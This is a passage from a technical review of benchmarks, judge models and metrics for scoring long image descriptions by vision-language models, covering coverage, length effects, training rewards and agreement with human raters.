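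For each region, Gemini 3.1 Pro filled in a structured record of its position, appearance, materials, written text and interactions with other things. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then used the records and images to write four-option questions in ten categories, including attributes, counting, text and camera features. Software removed near-duplicates, cutting the pool from 50,902 questions to 39,127, and a further selection of images left 26,062.

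Three annotators checked every remaining question against the image. An expert reviewed all their edits and a random 5% of the questions they had accepted unchanged. The checking took about 200 hours, or 28 seconds per question. The annotators deleted 1.6% of the questions, which left 25,650, or about 74 per image. Huang and colleagues don't report how many questions the annotators edited or how often two annotators would have agreed, so the number of remaining errors is hard to estimate.

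The default judge, Qwen3-32B, can answer any question with "not mentioned". If it gets $C$ of $M$ questions right and declines $U$, then

$$\underbrace{\frac{C}{M}}_{\text{Overall Accuracy}} = \underbrace{\frac{C}{M-U}}_{\text{Effective Accuracy}} \times \underbrace{\frac{M-U}{M}}_{\text{Coverage}}.$$

Overall Accuracy is Effective Accuracy times Coverage, just as item recall is precision over listed items times mention rate, with questions in place of facts. GPT-4o's Effective Accuracy of 94.46% and Coverage of 36.43% give an Overall Accuracy of 34.41%. The judge could answer little more than a third of the questions from GPT-4o's descriptions, but it was nearly always right when it answered.

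| Model | Effective Accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) | Overall Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.27 | 73.68 | 68.72 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.23 | 67.65 | 63.07 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.28 | 66.32 | 61.86 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 92.97 | 65.69 | 61.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.83 | 65.09 | 60.42 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93.05 | 62.80 | 58.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93.03 | 60.42 | 56.21 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93.32 | 59.90 | 55.90 |
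| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.73 | 59.41 | 55.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.38 | 58.28 | 54.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.16 | 56.86 | 52.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.93 | 50.54 | 47.47 |
| GPT-4o | 94.46 | 36.43 | 34.41 |

### Do models differ mainly in what they leave unsaid?

On these images, the 13 models differ almost entirely in how much their descriptions leave out. Effective Accuracy varies by less than two points across the models, while Coverage varies by 37 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro has twice GPT-4o's Overall Accuracy because the judge could answer twice as many questions from Gemini's descriptions. Even for Gemini, the judge declined to answer 26.3% of the questions and got only 5.0% wrong.

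The near-constant 93% probably reflects the test as much as the models. Every CapProbe question has to identify its object by position and appearance, which can give the answer away. One published question asks whether a young man holding a microphone and a skateboard is a security guard, a performer, an audience member or a stagehand. A judge hardly needs the description to answer it. Huang and colleagues tell the judge to use only the description, but they don't describe a filter like CaptionQA's, which removes questions that a model can answer without a description. Like precision over listed items, Effective Accuracy also ignores invented details that no question asks about.

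CaptionQA's results for documents offer a check because they include weaker models and harder material. Error rates vary between models there, but omissions still matter more. With the prompt for a long description, Effective Accuracy (the share of right answers divided by the share of questions that the judge attempted) is roughly 92% for GPT-5 and 78% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The judge got 36.7 percentage points more of the questions right with GPT-5's descriptions, and about 30 of those points came from questions that it declined to answer with LLaVA-OneVision's.

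### How much depends on the judge?

Huang and colleagues had two other language models judge the same descriptions from the three leading systems. The results show that an Overall Accuracy score means little unless the reader knows which model judged the descriptions.

| Model that wrote the descriptions | Qwen3-8B as judge | Qwen3-32B as judge | Llama-3.1-8B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.26 | 68.72 | 78.16 |
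| Qwen3.7-Plus | 38.53 | 63.07 | 74.27 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.06 | 61.86 | 73.07 |

Changing the judge shifts Gemini's score by 35 points, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst of the 13 models under the default judge. The three models compared stay in the same order, but that is a small sample. Five other models have Overall Accuracies between 53% and 56.3%, so a different judge could more easily reorder them.

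Huang and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how readily each judge declines to answer. If Qwen3-32B had guessed at random on the 26.3% of questions it declined for Gemini, it would have gained about 6.6 points and reached 75.3%, close to Llama's 78.2%. Differences in how often judges decline matter less under CaptionQA, which gives partial credit for declining. A judge that guesses at random on a four-option question instead of declining gains 0.25 on average under CapProbe's rule and loses 0.05 under CaptionQA's.

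Yang and colleagues chose their judge from four candidates. Given an empty description, Qwen2.5-72B correctly declined to answer 92.6% of the time, and its accuracy varied by only 0.02 points over repeated runs. GPT-5 did slightly better with empty descriptions and answered more questions correctly from real ones, but it was roughly a hundred times slower. They ran this comparison on descriptions pooled from many models, so it doesn't show whether a different judge would rank those models the same way.

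A consistent judge can still be too strict. If a description mentions "a man sprawled next to his bicycle", a person would conclude that he is lying down, but a judge that avoids inference might decline to say whether he is. Huang and colleagues compare language models only with one another. They would need people to answer the same questions from the same descriptions to find out which of the three judges is most like a person.

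### Does Gemini lead because it wrote the questions?

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest Coverage on CapProbe, but it also wrote the records behind every question, as well as some of the questions. This can favour Gemini, just as a model-written reference favours the model that wrote it. The human check doesn't remove the advantage, because an accurate question can still be about the kind of detail Gemini usually mentions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest testing with questions from other models.

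GPT-5.5 also wrote some of the questions but came second to last, so writing questions doesn't guarantee a good score. However, GPT-5.5 worked from Gemini's records, which gave Gemini more influence over which facts became questions.

CAPEval, the checklist benchmark by Liu, Wang and Zhang, allows a partial check because people wrote its references. Gemini 3.1 Pro also has the highest Coverage there, so its lead on CapProbe can't come entirely from Gemini's part in writing the questions. GPT-5.5 beats Qwen3-VL-32B on CAPEval but loses to it on CapProbe, and it trails Gemini by 7.4 points on CAPEval and 23.1 on CapProbe. Gemini's part in writing CapProbe may explain some of the wider margin, but the images and judges differ too, and Gemini's descriptions on CapProbe are two and a half times as long as GPT-5.5's.

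CaptionQA has a similar weakness. OpenAI's models wrote all its questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro screened them. Models from OpenAI and Google also lead its results, with scores of about 90.

### Signs, labels and documents

Written text in an image raises the question of whether a description has to reproduce the words or only convey what they mean. For a blind person in front of a bakery, "a bakery's sign" may be as good as "a sign reading BAKERY", but someone dealing with a medicine label or a tax form needs the exact characters. The issue is older than today's long descriptions. TextCaps, a dataset from 2020, combined captioning with "reading comprehension", in the words of its title.

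A multiple-choice question can require either a rough or an exact description, depending on its wrong options. Suppose the question is what the sign over the shop says. If the options are BAKERY, BANK, PHARMACY and FLORIST, a description that mentions "a sign for a bread shop" is enough, and so is one that misspells the word. If the options are BAKERY, BAKERS, BAKER'S and BAKEHOUSE, the description must transcribe the sign accurately. In CaptionQA and CapProbe, models generated the incorrect options, so the models largely determined how strict each question is.

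For its records, CapProbe prompts Gemini to copy every letter or symbol in a region, and one of the ten question categories covers signs, labels and other text. In the published example, the man with the microphone wears an AC/DC shirt and carries a skateboard. Gemini 3.1 Pro's description quotes the slogan on the shirt and gives the skateboard's brand as "blind". Qwen3.7-Plus's description also quotes the slogan but gives the brand as "Lone". GPT-5.5's description names the band and the skateboard's colours, but gives neither the slogan nor the brand. Huang and colleagues list counting, camera features and attributes as the weakest categories, and scene perception and recognition as relatively strong ones. They put text in neither group.

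In CaptionQA's document domain, a description often has to be exact. The taxonomy includes percentages, decimal points, currency symbols, and the difference between "10 km" and "10k". A description of "a chart of rising revenue" would answer a question about the trend but not one about the scale of the axis. Averaged over all models, descriptions score 79.0 on document content, 75.5 on charts, 74.6 on tables and 64.7 on structure, which covers layout and alignment. For one question, about which side of their rows some figures are on, the judge did not get the right answer from any model's description. Models therefore report a page's content better than its layout, which matters if a program has to match a number with its label.

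Larger models do not always perform better on documents. With the plain prompt, the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4.1V scored 87.9, while the 72-billion-parameter NVLM-D scored 65.3. On product pages, Yang and colleagues report that models capture brand names (85%) and product titles (82%) better than fine print (68%) and specifications (65%).

The CAPability benchmark by Liu and colleagues suggests that models are more likely to report text they can read than most other details they can recognize. The seven largest or strongest models failed to report between 4.5% and 13.7% of the text that they could read when asked, compared with 24.1% to 39.6% of the colours they could identify when asked. The benchmark drew its text items from the output of a text-recognition program. GPT-4o's descriptions mentioned 88.8% of these items and got 93.5% of those right, so they correctly reported 83.0% of all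 the text items.

CAPEval requires more, because its annotators transcribed all legible text word for word, without translating it, and recorded its layout, font and colour. Text accounts for 1,800 of the 14,965 checklist items and appears in the lists for 217 of the 300 images. On the images devoted to text and interfaces, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 80.9 on Coverage, almost the same as on the whole set, while LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B scores 30.2, down from 41.2 on the whole set. These scores include every listed fact about the images, not only the words in them, but they suggest that weak and strong models differ more in reading text than in describing everyday scenes.

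### What decides which questions a benchmark asks?

Both benchmarks count every question equally, so a topic's weight depends on how many questions are about it. Yang and colleagues argue that a description should capture the details that matter for its use, and they chose the categories in their taxonomies accordingly. But the question generator determines how much each category counts. In the embodied AI domain, 46% of the questions concern the perception of objects and 5% concern motion and change, because the models generated more questions about objects, not because anyone judged object perception to be that much more useful to a robot.

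CapProbe's prompt is to write as many questions as possible about each region, and about 14 per region are kept. Images have an average of 5.4 regions, so each region accounts for nearly a fifth of the score. If the software outlines the cyclist in the street photograph as a separate region, omitting him will therefore lower a description's score by more than the one tenth it would lose on the flat list of ten facts. Omitting the sky will lower the score by about as much. If the software does not outline the cyclist, there may be no questions about him. Huang and colleagues have not measured how often their regions omit something that people would consider important.

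The questions also contain information that a person would have to get from the description. For example, one question might be what the woman kneeling beside the injured cyclist is wearing. A judge given description B will decline to answer, and B will lose one point. A person who has only B doesn't know that anyone is injured, so they have no reason to ask. Descriptions A and C still get the same score, because the judge finds the cyclist as easily at the end of C as at the start of A.

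## Do longer descriptions score higher?

Item recall never falls when a writer adds a true statement. The statement raises recall if it matches a listed item that the description lacked, and otherwise leaves recall unchanged. Adding the five facts that description A of the street omits would raise its recall from 0.5 to 1. If the writer then mentioned a cracked kerb and a rusty drain cover, recall would stay at 1.

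Precision doesn't discourage this either if the judge checks claims against the image, because a true claim can't lower the share of claims that are true. False claims do lower precision, but F1 is a weak deterrent even against guessing. Suppose a claim counts as correct only if it matches a listed item. If $k$ of a description's $n$ claims match different items on a list of $m$, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{m+n}.$$

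Adding a claim raises the expected F1 if its chance of matching a new item exceeds $k/(m+n)$, which is half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.6, any further claim with more than a 30% chance of matching raises the expected score. To limit length, a benchmark needs a rule about length, such as a penalty for extra words or a score per word.

### How much does length add to the score?

The model that writes longer descriptions scores higher in some comparisons and lower in others. In CompreCap, MiniGPT4-v2 wrote 350 words on average and covered 56.7% of the annotated objects, while GPT-4o covered 72.8% in 108 words. On CapProbe's multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 561 tokens and reached an Overall Accuracy of 68.7%, while GPT-5.5 used 222 tokens and reached 47.5%. The models in each pair differ in ability as well as description length.

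CapProbe gave all 13 models the same prompt, a plain request to describe the image in detail. In the figures Huang and colleagues report, average description length has a correlation of 0.88 with Overall Accuracy. Length doesn't fully determine the score, though. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-397B both average 409 tokens, yet the larger model scores almost seven points higher. It also slightly outscores Qwen3.5-122B, which averages 553 tokens.

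*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* compares four versions of the same small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on images from ImageInWords. CapRL is a training method that rewards descriptions that a language model can use to answer questions, and PAGER is the paper's own method, explained below.

| Version | Average tokens | DCScore | CAPTURE | Facts per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate PixMo-Cap | 131 | 0.402 | 0.622 | 6.27 |
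| Original model | 257 | 0.507 | 0.638 | 5.46 |
| PAGER | 412 | 0.526 | 0.642 | 3.43 |
| CapRL | 475 | 0.552 | 0.640 | 3.20 |

DCScore rises with each increase in length, on DOCCI images too. CAPTURE hardly changes. DCScore may respond more to length because it credits true details that aren't in the reference. The versions also differ in training, so length may not explain all of the difference.

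PAGER's descriptions are 155 tokens longer than the original model's, but both contain about 14 facts, estimated by multiplying average length by average facts per token. This rough estimate suggests that much of the added text repeats or elaborates on facts already stated.

### What density rewards

Huang and colleagues account for length by dividing by it. For image $i$, let $C_i$ be the number of questions that the judge answers correctly, $M_i$ the number of questions and $T_i$ the length of the description in tokens. The density is

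$$d_i = \frac{C_i}{M_i T_i} \times 1000,$$

or accuracy per thousand tokens. The average figures for the two models give

$$\text{Gemini 3.1 Pro: } \frac{0.6872}{561} \times 1000 = 1.22, \qquad \text{GPT-5.5: } \frac{0.4747}{222} \times 1000 = 2.14.$$

The published mean per-image densities are somewhat higher, at 1.34 and 2.53. They weight every image equally, so unusually short descriptions with high densities raise the mean. Huang and colleagues also report a Global Density, which divides all correct answers by the sum of $M_i T_i$ over all images and so gives long descriptions more weight. This is 1.19 for Gemini and 2.08 for GPT-5.5.

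The judge correctly answers about 35 of the 74 questions about an average image from GPT-5.5's description, and about 51 from Gemini's. GPT-5.5 uses roughly 6 tokens per correct answer, while Gemini uses about 21 additional tokens for each of its 16 additional correct answers. The extra detail might be useful to a blind reader but may not be worth the price to someone who pays by the token.

Density favours descriptions that stop early. A new sentence raises density only if it is denser than the text so far, and sentences about the lesser details that make a description complete usually aren't. GPT-4o has the highest mean density (2.55) and the lowest accuracy of the 13 models. Huang and colleagues therefore plot density against Coverage. GPT-5.5 beats GPT-4o on both Coverage and Global Density, but no model ranks first on both.

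In the street example, using item recall in place of accuracy and words in place of tokens, description A has a density of 17.9, B 24.1 and C 19.2. C scores higher than A because it states the same facts in two fewer words, partly by mentioning the cyclist in a subordinate clause. The two-word description "Wet asphalt" scores higher than all three, at 50. Density also penalizes true details that no question covers, just as it penalizes padding.

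### Where do long descriptions go wrong?

*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* examines descriptions by six models of 198 images from ImageInWords and DOCCI. A language model splits each reference into claims. A language judge, Qwen3-8B, then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or missing in the model's description, and quotes the passage that supports or contradicts it. To measure position, the researchers number the description's $n$ sentences and assign sentence $k$ to quarter

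$$q = \left\lfloor \frac{4(k-1)}{n} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

A sentence counts as supported if it supports at least one claim, contradicted if it only contradicts claims, and generic if the judge doesn't cite it for any claim. An omission has no position in the description because there is no passage to quote, but the share of generic sentences shows where a description stops adding listed facts.

The table averages the published figures for the six models. Sentences count for more if they bear on several claims or on claims with more weight.

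| Quarter of the description | Supported (%) | Contradicted (%) | Generic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53 | 37 | 10 |
| Second | 45 | 47 | 7 |
| Third | 43 | 47 | 10 |
| Last | 33 | 39 | 28 |

Contradictions peak in the middle of a description, where models add finer attributes and relations. They rise in all six models, by an average of 10 percentage points compared with the first quarter. Towards the end, contradictions fall again, but the generic share nearly triples. Three of the six models make fewer contradicted statements in the last quarter than in the first. The models mostly run out of things to report and write sentences such as "the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant", rather than getting steadily less accurate. The generic share also rises by 13 points in GPT-5.5 and 12 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the pattern isn't limited to small models.

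A generic sentence could still contain a correct detail that the reference lacks. Two volunteers checked about 100 generic sentences from the ends of Qwen3-VL-4B's descriptions against the images. They judged 88% to be filler, 8% correct and 4% wrong.

The share of supported claims in human references stays at about 95% to the end, but this comparison is weak because the judge checked each reference against claims extracted from the same text. The results also don't show that a late position causes errors, because models may describe obvious things first, which would make the later claims harder.

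The proposed remedy, PAGER, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several descriptions of an image, a reward function scores them, and training makes descriptions like the better ones more likely. PAGER's reward has four parts:

- credit for supported claims, minus half as much for contradicted ones;
- a bonus for supported details and relations in the middle two quarters;
- a penalty for generic sentences in the last quarter;
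- a penalty for length above a budget.

In early tests, rewarding coverage alone led the model to repeat or reword heavily weighted details. A fixed length limit then cut too much from descriptions of busy images. PAGER therefore allows 512 characters plus 100 for each claim in the reference. A description that exceeds this limit by $x$ characters loses $0.05 \log(1+x)$. The logarithm makes the penalty grow more slowly as the excess increases, so it stays mild even for descriptions that are far too long.

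In unweighted sentence counts, PAGER reduced the mid-description rise in Qwen3-VL-4B's contradictions from 9.6 points to 3.6. In the last quarter of the descriptions, the share of supported sentences rose from 29.0% to 43.6%, while contradicted sentences fell from 29.8% to 23.5% and generic ones from 41.2% to 32.9%. A simpler reward that gave more weight to later content reduced generic sentences in that quarter slightly more, to 30.7%, but 29.1% of sentences there were still contradicted, compared with 23.5% under PAGER.

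PAGER's sample description of an arcade machine still contains some padding. It repeats colours and textures, then ends with assurances about the description itself, including "All visible text is legible and transcribed as shown."

### Does asking for more detail help?

Changing the wording of a prompt can change the same model's score. In CompreCap, adding a hint to the prompt raised scores, while in CaptionQA, adding a list of topics lowered them.

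Zhang and colleagues asked models to correct their own descriptions. Without extra training, Qwen2-VL-7B's object recall on 500 DOCCI images fell by 0.7 points, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's barely changed. The revised descriptions were shorter on average, but the instruction asked for better descriptions, not longer ones. None of these experiments isolates the effect of asking for more detail.

### SC-Captioner: rewards for what a revision changes

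Because prompting failed, Zhang and colleagues trained models to revise. In their method, SC-Captioner, a model writes a draft and then revises it. The Factual parser extracts objects, attributes and relations from the draft, the revision and a reference description. The reward depends on which elements the revision adds or removes.

For each added or removed object, let $s$ be its highest similarity to any object in the reference. An addition scores $s - \tau_a$ and a removal scores $\tau_r - s$, where $\tau_a$ and $\tau_r$ are fixed thresholds. Adding an object that the reference contains therefore scores above zero, as does removing one that it lacks. Clear successes receive a bonus. A separate penalty applies when the model adds an object that is not in the reference or removes one that is. Attributes follow similar rules, but relations have no penalty because they are harder to match.

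Repeating an object from the draft does not increase the reward, because the reward compares sets. Naming the object again with a synonym might increase it, if the parser's output lists the synonym as a new object.

The table shows object scores for Qwen2-VL-7B on the same DOCCI images. All rows except the first describe revised texts.

| Training | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
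| None (first draft) | 83.7 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| Imitation of human-corrected descriptions | 80.5 | 62.2 | 69.3 |
| Imitation, then rewards without punishment | 77.5 | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| Imitation, then the full reward | 80.2 | 66.0 | 71.6 |

Imitation raises recall more than the rewards do. Without the penalty, the model finds slightly more objects but makes more mistakes. F1 is almost the same with or without the penalty, so it barely reflects how accurate the added details are.

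### VCap: a reward for facts beyond the reference

SC-Captioner can punish a true addition that the reference happens to lack. VCap, by Lu and colleagues (a different team from CompreCap's), uses the reference only as a sample of the facts in an image. Suppose the image contains $N$ facts, the reference has a random $m$ of them, and a description states $c$ facts correctly and makes $e$ errors. The chance that the description covers everything in the reference is

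$$P_{\text{comp}} = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1} \frac{c-i}{N-i}.$$

Each factor is the chance that the next reference fact is among the $c$ correct ones, given that the earlier ones were. In the same model, each error concerns one of the $N$ facts, and the reference exposes it only if it contains that fact. The chance that every error escapes is

$$P_{\text{corr}} = \prod_{j=0}^{e-1} \frac{N-m-j}{N-j}.$$

Both are *hypergeometric* probabilities, which describe random draws without replacement.

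Suppose the photograph contained only the ten facts listed for the street, and a reference included three of them at random. Description A, with five facts, would cover all three with probability $\frac{5}{10}\cdot\frac{4}{9}\cdot\frac{3}{8} = 0.08$. For Description B, with seven, the probability would be 0.29, and a description with all ten would always cover them. If a description got two facts wrong, the probability that neither was in the reference would be $\frac{7}{10}\cdot\frac{6}{9} = 0.47$.

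A larger reference changes these probabilities, but the best description is always the one with every fact and no errors. Lu and colleagues argue that a model trained with a weak reference can therefore surpass that reference. However, the formulas don't penalise length, and they give B a higher score than A.

In practice, the training never calculates these probabilities. A vision-language model compares the description with the reference and lists apparent omissions and contradictions. It checks each one against the image and ignores those that the image doesn't confirm. It then gives scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality, which combine as

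$$r = 0.05\,s_{\text{corr}} + 0.04\,s_{\text{comp}} + 0.01\,s_{\text{txt}}.$$

The text quality score rewards concision and penalises self-praise such as "all elements have been described", which a model could otherwise use to inflate its score. But text quality makes up at most a tenth of the reward, so little discourages long descriptions.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B in two rounds, both starting from the original model. The first round used references written by the original model, and the second used references written by the first-round model. On DeCapBench, recall rose from 55.6% to 58.8% after the first round and 60.9% after the second. Precision rose from 82.7% to 87.8%, then fell to 86.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 60.1% for recall and 86.3% for precision. When first-round training left out the completeness score, recall was 55.3%, no better than before training.

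These gains came with very long descriptions. On 500 images, the second-round model averaged 1,511 words per description, compared with 351 to 497 for four rivals. Human annotators checked the omissions and errors that a judge model had proposed.

| Model | Average words | Confirmed omissions | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCap, second round | 1,511 | 4,137 | 494 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 497 | 4,289 | 442 |
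| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 446 | 6,964 | 576 |
| GPT-5.4 | 372 | 7,997 | 996 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 351 | 9,749 | 593 |

VCap left out far less than GPT-5.4, but only 4% less than Seed 2.0 Pro, with three times as many words. Even that small lead may be overstated, because the judge looked for omissions by comparing each description with the other four. The details in VCap's very long description could reveal omissions in the others, but not in its own.

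The published samples suggest that some of the extra length comes from repetition and reflections on mood. In one sample, a flowering tree stands in front of a street with three pedestrians. The second-round description gives the building's colour, repeats it in a paragraph about the palette, and ends with reflections on "fleeting moments" and seasonal change. It also omits a utility pole and a pale band on a pedestrian's clothing, both of which the first-round description included. The annotators' instructions excluded mood and atmosphere, so the reflections could add length without any risk of a confirmed error.

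## Do coverage scores agree with human judges?

VCap's longest descriptions leave out the fewest details, but a reader might still prefer a shorter text that gets to the point. To test whether a metric's scores match human judgment, researchers have people judge a set of descriptions, score the same descriptions with the metric, and measure the agreement. The most important collections of human judgments for long descriptions are CapArena, DOCENT and LongCap-Arena. Raters received quite different instructions for each, so a metric can do well on one and badly on another.

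### How to compare a metric with people

In many tests, a person reads two descriptions of the same image and picks the better one or declares a tie. The description with the higher score counts as the metric's choice, and a very small difference in scores counts as a tie. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the metric's choice matches the person's.

Researchers also rank the models twice, once by human votes and once by the metric, and compute a rank correlation. When there are no ties, the two usual measures are

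$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} \ \text{(Spearman)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{n_{\text{same}} - n_{\text{opposite}}}{n(n-1)/2} \ \text{(Kendall)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models, $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, and $n_{\text{same}}$ and $n_{\text{opposite}}$ count the pairs of models that the two rankings put in the same or the opposite order. Both measures run from −1 to 1. If a metric swaps the top two of four models, $\rho$ is 0.8 and $\tau$ is 0.67.

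A metric can be wrong about many individual pairs and still rank models well, because errors cancel out over thousands of pairs unless they always favour the same models.

### CapArena: which description is better?

*CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,522 judgments of descriptions by 14 models and by people. The images and the human descriptions came from DOCCI. The raters were graduate students in natural language processing, including four of the paper's authors. At first they scored single descriptions from 1 to 5, but their scores were inconsistent. Most descriptions covered the main content of the image, which made exact grades hard to assign, so the raters compared pairs of descriptions instead.

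To turn the votes into a ranking, they gave each model $i$ a strength $\xi_i$ and chose the strengths that best fit the votes under the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_i-\xi_j)}}.$$

Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and a lead of 1 means winning 73% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues told raters to weigh accuracy and informativeness, to penalise invented objects heavily, and not to favour a description for its length. Because no description can include everything, raters had to "subjectively judge which aspects of the image are important". The researchers also suggested imagining that a visually impaired person had asked for the description.

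In a check on 400 pairs, annotators agreed with each other 78.2% of the time. Cheng and colleagues attributed the remaining disagreement to differing views about which aspects of an image to emphasise, not to carelessness. When they compared annotators with metrics and counted ties as a separate outcome, agreement among annotators was 68.3%. It ranged from 81.0% for models ranked far apart to 62.0% for those ranked close together.

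The table compares some metrics with the human votes. The first row and the GPT-4o row come from Cheng and colleagues, and the others come from Ananthram and colleagues, who tested PoSh on the same collection. LLaVA-Critic is an open vision-language model trained to judge other models' output, and METEOR is an older word-matching metric that accepts synonyms.

| Judge or metric | Pair accuracy (%) | Spearman, models | Kendall, models |
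|---|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 68.3 | – | – |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 64.0 | 0.987 | 0.934 |
| GPT-4o with a reference | 62.7 | 0.943 | 0.846 |
| PoSh | 59.2 | 0.931 | 0.796 |
| Longer text wins | 58.7 | 0.710 | 0.582 |
| METEOR | 57.6 | 0.785 | 0.582 |
| CAPTURE | 52.5 | 0.613 | 0.538 |
| BLEU-4 | 47.4 | 0.424 | 0.319 |
| SPICE | 41.7 | 0.275 | 0.231 |
| CLIPScore | 32.5 | −0.574 | −0.451 |

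Always choosing the longer description agrees with people more often than CAPTURE does, and it also ranks the models more as they do, even though the raters were told not to reward length. Length probably correlates with qualities they did reward. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, writes the shortest descriptions of the models tested and is also one of the weakest. But longer descriptions don't always win. In CapArena-Auto, an automated version with GPT-4o as the judge, Hunyuan's descriptions are three times as long as CogVLM's but lose to them more often than they win.

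PoSh agrees with human judges on only slightly more pairs than the length rule does, but its model ranking is much closer to the human ranking. This is probably because the length rule's errors all favour wordy models, while PoSh's are more scattered. Cheng and colleagues measured this kind of bias as the difference between a model's win rate under a metric and its win rate under human votes. It averaged 8.2 percentage points for METEOR and 4.4 for GPT-4o as a judge, and the length rule was strongly biased.

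A metric with scattered errors can therefore compare models across a whole benchmark, but a 59% match on single pairs is much weaker grounds for rejecting one description or rewarding it in training. The model-level correlation also depends on the procedure. CAPTURE's correlation with the human ranking was 0.613 when Cheng and colleagues rescored their own pairs, and 0.763 when they compared the rankings from whole benchmarks.

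In the human votes, leading models such as GPT-4o matched or surpassed DOCCI's human writers. In one example, GPT-4o mentions posters in a building's windows that the human writer left out. CAPTURE would count the posters as an error if it used the human text as its reference.

### DOCENT: mistakes and omissions apart

Each vote in CapArena reflects the overall quality of a description. Ananthram and colleagues had people judge mistakes and omissions separately in DOCENT, their collection of artworks with expert descriptions. For 100 of the works, 24 art history students judged descriptions written by four models. Half of the students marked the exact passages with mistakes or omissions, producing 300 judgments that took about 18 minutes each. The other half compared pairs of descriptions, rating mistakes, omissions and overall quality separately from "much better" to "much worse". They made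 600 comparisons, which took about five minutes each.

The students mentally corrected a description's narrow mistakes before looking for omissions, so calling a woman a man counted as a mistake but not as an omission. Their idea of coverage is therefore closer to a mention rate than to item recall.

Agreement among the students was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51 for mistakes, 0.46 for overall quality and 0.41 for omissions. Ananthram and colleagues explain that comparing two long texts requires weighing many small errors against each other, which makes the judgment more subjective.

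The table shows the Spearman correlation, over pairs of descriptions, between the difference in their scores and the students' comparisons. These figures aren't comparable with the correlations for CapArena, which are for rankings of whole models.

| Metric | Mistakes | Omissions | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with image and reference | 0.604 | 0.477 | 0.602 |
| PoSh | 0.519 | 0.581 | 0.599 |
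| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.412 | 0.509 | 0.546 |
| DCScore | 0.541 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| SPICE | 0.308 | 0.464 | 0.458 |
| CAPTURE | 0.259 | 0.447 | 0.453 |
| Longer text wins | −0.270 | −0.002 | −0.160 |

On DOCENT, PoSh beats the best open-weight alternative, LLaVA-Critic, by about 0.05 on overall quality and 0.07 on omissions. GPT-5 does as well as PoSh overall but worse on omissions. DOCENT suits PoSh, because PoSh and the students both go through an expert's text detail by detail, and the same team created PoSh and DOCENT. On CapArena, LLaVA-Critic did better, which Ananthram and colleagues attribute partly to CapArena's simpler images. When they looked only at images with three or more people, PoSh ranked the models slightly better (0.727 against 0.686), but that left only 167 judgments for ranking 14 models.

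A single correlation with overall quality can hide how well a metric detects omissions, as DCScore's results show. In Ye and colleagues' own test, DCScore matched human ratings far more closely than CAPTURE did, but on DOCENT the two are almost equal for overall quality. There, DCScore is much better than CAPTURE at detecting mistakes but slightly worse at detecting omissions, which Ananthram and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's failure to extract every detail of the reference. The two tests use different images and types of correlation, but DCScore's advantage in Ye and colleagues' test may come more from measuring accuracy than from measuring coverage.

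Description length was unrelated to the students' judgments of omissions. There were only four models, so this may reflect which of them happened to be wordy.

A metric can agree with human judges about which description omits more, yet may still be unable to find the missing passages. In finding missing passages, PoSh had an F1 of 0.680, compared with 0.658 for a simpler method that compares graph elements as vectors and 0.499 for random guessing. In finding mistakes, its F1 was 0.580, compared with 0.503 for guessing. Each score is the highest the method could reach at any threshold.

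### LongCap-Arena: how much detail is there?

Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025), in *VELA*, asked people to rate descriptions separately, on a five-point scale, for descriptiveness (how much of the image the description covers), relevance (only its errors) and fluency (its language). Their dataset, LongCap-Arena, has 32,246 judgments by 1,020 online workers, who rated ten models' descriptions of images from DCI. At least three people judged each description.

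To get the top descriptiveness rating, a text had to cover "all observed objects and relationships". Workers also saw a version of the image in which segmentation software had coloured in each object, to show how much detail to expect. This kind of display makes a lamp post look about as important as a person.

The VELA metric is trained to predict these ratings. It uses a language model to compare a description with the references and a separate component to compare it with the image. On two test sets, its Kendall correlations with the descriptiveness ratings were 0.564 and 0.540, while GPT-4o without references reached 0.541 and 0.436. The ratings are worth keeping separate because BLEU's correlations with descriptiveness were 0.286 and 0.320, but its correlations with relevance were only 0.024 and −0.101. Word overlap with a reference is therefore a weak sign of detail and doesn't indicate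 that a description is true. Matsuda and colleagues didn't include CAPTURE or DCScore in their comparison.

The VELA paper calls its metric's performance "superhuman" because VELA's descriptiveness scores agreed more closely with the collected ratings than individual people's did (0.561 and 0.489). But each target is an average over several raters, and VELA had trained on nearly 12,000 ratings from the same process. A model that learns to predict a group's average can easily come closer to it than one person whose standards differ slightly, without being a better judge of the image. On the first test set, VELA's lead over individual people is also smaller than the variation between training runs.

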